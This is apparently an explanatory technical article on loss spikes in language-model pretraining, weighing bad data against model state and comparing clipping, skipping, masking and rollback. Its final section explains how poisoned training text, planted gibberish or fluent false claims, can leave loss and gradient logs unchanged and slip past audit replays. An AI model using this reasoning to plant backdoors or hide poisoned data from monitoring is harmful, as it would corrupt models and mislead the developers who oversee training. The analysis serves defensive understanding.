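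Repetition could produce a large gradient even if the model predicts each token fairly well. Repeating the same few tokens probably makes their gradients more alike, so they add up instead of largely cancelling, but this explanation hasn't been tested.

Repeated text did not reliably cause spikes. The same text could cause a spike in a large model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data, or with the data in one order but not after reshuffling. Walsh and colleagues also found sequences associated with spikes in other batches that had not spiked, so a smooth log does not prove that the data were free of such text.

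### Bad text or a vulnerable model

These exceptions leave it unclear whether bad text causes spikes or only triggers them in a model that is already unstable. The debate goes back to PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google announced in 2022. Its loss spiked more than 20 times during training. Kumar and colleagues write that after each spike, Google's researchers returned to an earlier checkpoint and skipped several hundred batches.

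*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spikes did not recur when the researchers replayed the same batches from a different checkpoint. The success of skipping had seemed to point to bad data, but the replay shows that the text was not enough to cause a spike by itself. The text may still have contributed, because the original checkpoint may have been vulnerable to those batches in particular.

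Restarting from the original checkpoint with the same batches would be a useful control. Wang and colleagues found that tiny numerical differences can trigger a spike when a model is in certain states, so a restart could avoid a spike by chance, even if no batches are skipped.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Ant Group trained Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters. The clipping threshold was 1, and batches grew from 2,560 to 8,960 sequences of about 4,000 tokens. The Ling team attributes loss spikes mainly to particular combinations of data and optimizer state, and sometimes to faulty hardware. So when its training program detects a spike, it skips the update and scatters the batch's data at random over later batches. If the spike persists, the program lowers the learning rate for that step.

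The team found that this reduced the harm from spikes. If the returned text causes no further trouble, it was probably not harmful in every context. But the retry changes both the model's state and the other text in the batch, so we can't tell which change mattered. Returning the whole batch at a later step would separate the two effects.

The timing of loss spikes in another run suggests that the model's state contributed to them. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on batches of 1,200 sequences of 8,192 tokens. The great majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run, and they were especially frequent in the first 20%. If junk text was spread evenly over the run, the model must have become less sensitive to it. The learning rate was also falling, which could explain part of the decline in spikes.

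To test the role of the data more directly, Chen and colleagues provoked spikes in small models by raising the learning rate, with batches of 262,144 tokens and global norm clipping at 1. When a batch's loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average, they skipped the batch and restored an earlier optimizer state, but further spikes soon followed. In a model with 162 million parameters, leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the most extreme losses removed the major spikes from the loss curve, but the model learned less well overall.

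Ordinary text can produce extreme losses during a spike. At the peak of one spike, the worst prediction on held-out text was for the end of the word "Commandery". The loss on that token was 610, compared with 11.5 for a token given a probability of one in 100,000. Replacing the preceding token with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. The model had not been training on this text, so the extreme loss reflected the model's state at that moment.

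Such losses can dominate a batch's average even when they are rare. In a batch of 262,144 tokens, 0.2% is about 520 tokens. If each has a loss of 600, together they raise the average loss by about 1.2.

Changes to the model or its arithmetic also prevented spikes without data filtering. Chen and colleagues added learnable scaling factors to the normalization layers, which control the size of the model's internal values. The factors greatly reduced spikes in five pairs of runs with matching random seeds.

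They also studied a slower kind of failure, in which the loss rises late in training and never recovers. In models with 28 million parameters, all five runs failed this way when the output layer used the usual 16-bit arithmetic, but none did with 32-bit arithmetic. Walsh and colleagues had similar success when they changed the starting weights. In a setup designed to produce spikes quickly, the change reduced the share of steps with an extreme gradient norm from 0.40% to 0.03%.

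The table sets out what each of these tests changed:

| Test | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, replay | The checkpoint, with the same batches | No spike |
| OLMo 2, masking | Repeated text left out of the loss | Fewer gradient spikes |
| OLMo 2, initialization | The starting weights | Far fewer gradient spikes |
| Chen and colleagues, skipping | High-loss batches left out | Spikes delayed |
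| Chen and colleagues, normalization | Learnable scaling factors added | Far fewer sudden spikes |
| Chen and colleagues, precision | 32-bit instead of 16-bit output layer | No late failures |

On this evidence, text can set off a spike, but the state of the model largely determines whether it does. The masking experiment is the best evidence that data matter, because removing one kind of text reduced the number of spikes. More tests support the role of the model's state, and some of them showed larger effects.

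The skipping result may apply less well to large runs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully transfer to larger models. They provoked sudden spikes with learning rates of 0.1 and above, hundreds of times higher than Open-1B's peak of 0.00045. At such high rates, a model is close to instability and may fail on almost any batch. In Open-1B, nearly 42,000 steps passed between the two batches that triggered the skipping rule.

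Open-1B's developers also saw large gradients unrelated to the training text. In an earlier attempt, the gradient norm of the first layers rose above 1,000 after about 2,000 steps. They replaced one component after another until they traced the problem to how the program rounded weights to 8-bit numbers. A developer who blamed the data might have skipped batches indefinitely.

### What each response does with the bad sample

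Clipping, skipping, masking and rollback can all keep a run going, but they differ in how much the model learns from the bad sample and from the good text around it.

| Response | Bad sample | Rest of the batch | Later in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Shortened, but still learned from | Shortened by the same factor | Nothing further |
| Skipping the update | Discarded | Discarded | Returns only if the data are repeated |
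| Skipping and retrying | Discarded for now | Discarded for now | Both return in other batches |
| Masking | Masked tokens add nothing to the loss | Kept | Masked again if they recur |
| Rollback | Removed from the weights | Removed, with all updates since the checkpoint | Returns unless the developer skips those batches |

A gradient can still have an outsized effect after clipping. In Open-1B, clipping would have reduced the gradient of length 6.88 to length 1, still eight times the median length. Skipping the step kept the gradient out of the weights and Adam's stored averages. The ten skipped steps contained about 47 million tokens, or 0.01% of the training data, and nearly all of those tokens were probably harmless.

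Retrying recovers that good text. But if the batch contained poison, retrying also exposes the model to it again, and under different conditions the poison may no longer cause a spike. A developer worried about attackers would be safer setting the data aside for inspection.

Masking discards the least text, but it requires a rule for choosing what to mask. The OLMo 2 rule targets only long repetition, which is rarely useful to learn. A rule based on high loss also removes rare words, difficult passages and correct but surprising facts. This may be why the model learned less well when Chen and colleagues masked high-loss tokens.

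Rollback is the only one of these responses that undoes what the model has learned, which matters when the damage takes time to appear. The K2-V2 program restarted training only if the loss stayed above one limit throughout a window of steps and exceeded a higher limit within it. By then, the bad batch had affected the weights and the optimizer's averages. The program ignored brief spikes because the model usually recovered from them and restarts are expensive. Kumar and colleagues cite a 65-billion-parameter model whose developers needed 30 extra days and 129 megawatt-hours of electricity to deal with loss spikes.

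The Ling team also used a method between clipping the whole batch and clipping each example. Groups of processors, called workers, trained separately for several steps before the program combined their changes to the weights. The program excluded workers whose changes were abnormal compared with their recent history, reduced the influence of noisy ones, and clipped very large changes. If a document was bad, the run could therefore lose one worker's contribution instead of everyone's. The method still depends on the document making that worker's change stand out.

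### Poison that leaves the logs unchanged

All of these safeguards, except masking by a fixed text pattern, respond to a rise in the loss or in the size of a gradient or update. A few poisoned sequences in a large batch may not cause a noticeable rise. Suppose one of the 1,152 sequences in an Open-1B batch was poisoned and had a gradient of length 10, at right angles to that of the rest of the batch. It would raise a batch gradient norm of 0.128 by only about 0.2%. The norm normally varies by much more than that, and one ordinary step in twenty had a norm above 0.226.

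The loss would hardly change either. The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues planted contained up to 900 random tokens each, which makes them more conspicuous than most poisoned text. If the model gave each of those tokens a probability of one in 100,000, a single document would raise the average loss of a batch of 4.7 million tokens by less than 0.002. Fluent text containing a false claim would raise it even less.

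Checking the loss on individual samples might catch some of this poison. The Ling team removed samples whose loss did not fall when it adjusted its mixture of training data. This could remove random tokens, which stay unpredictable, but it would probably miss a fluent falsehood that appears in many documents, because a model soon learns to predict it.

Outsiders can use Open-1B's audit software to replay training steps and check that Gensyn trained the model on the data it declared and did not secretly add a backdoor. This check would not detect web pages in the declared data that an attacker had already poisoned, because the replay would still match exactly.
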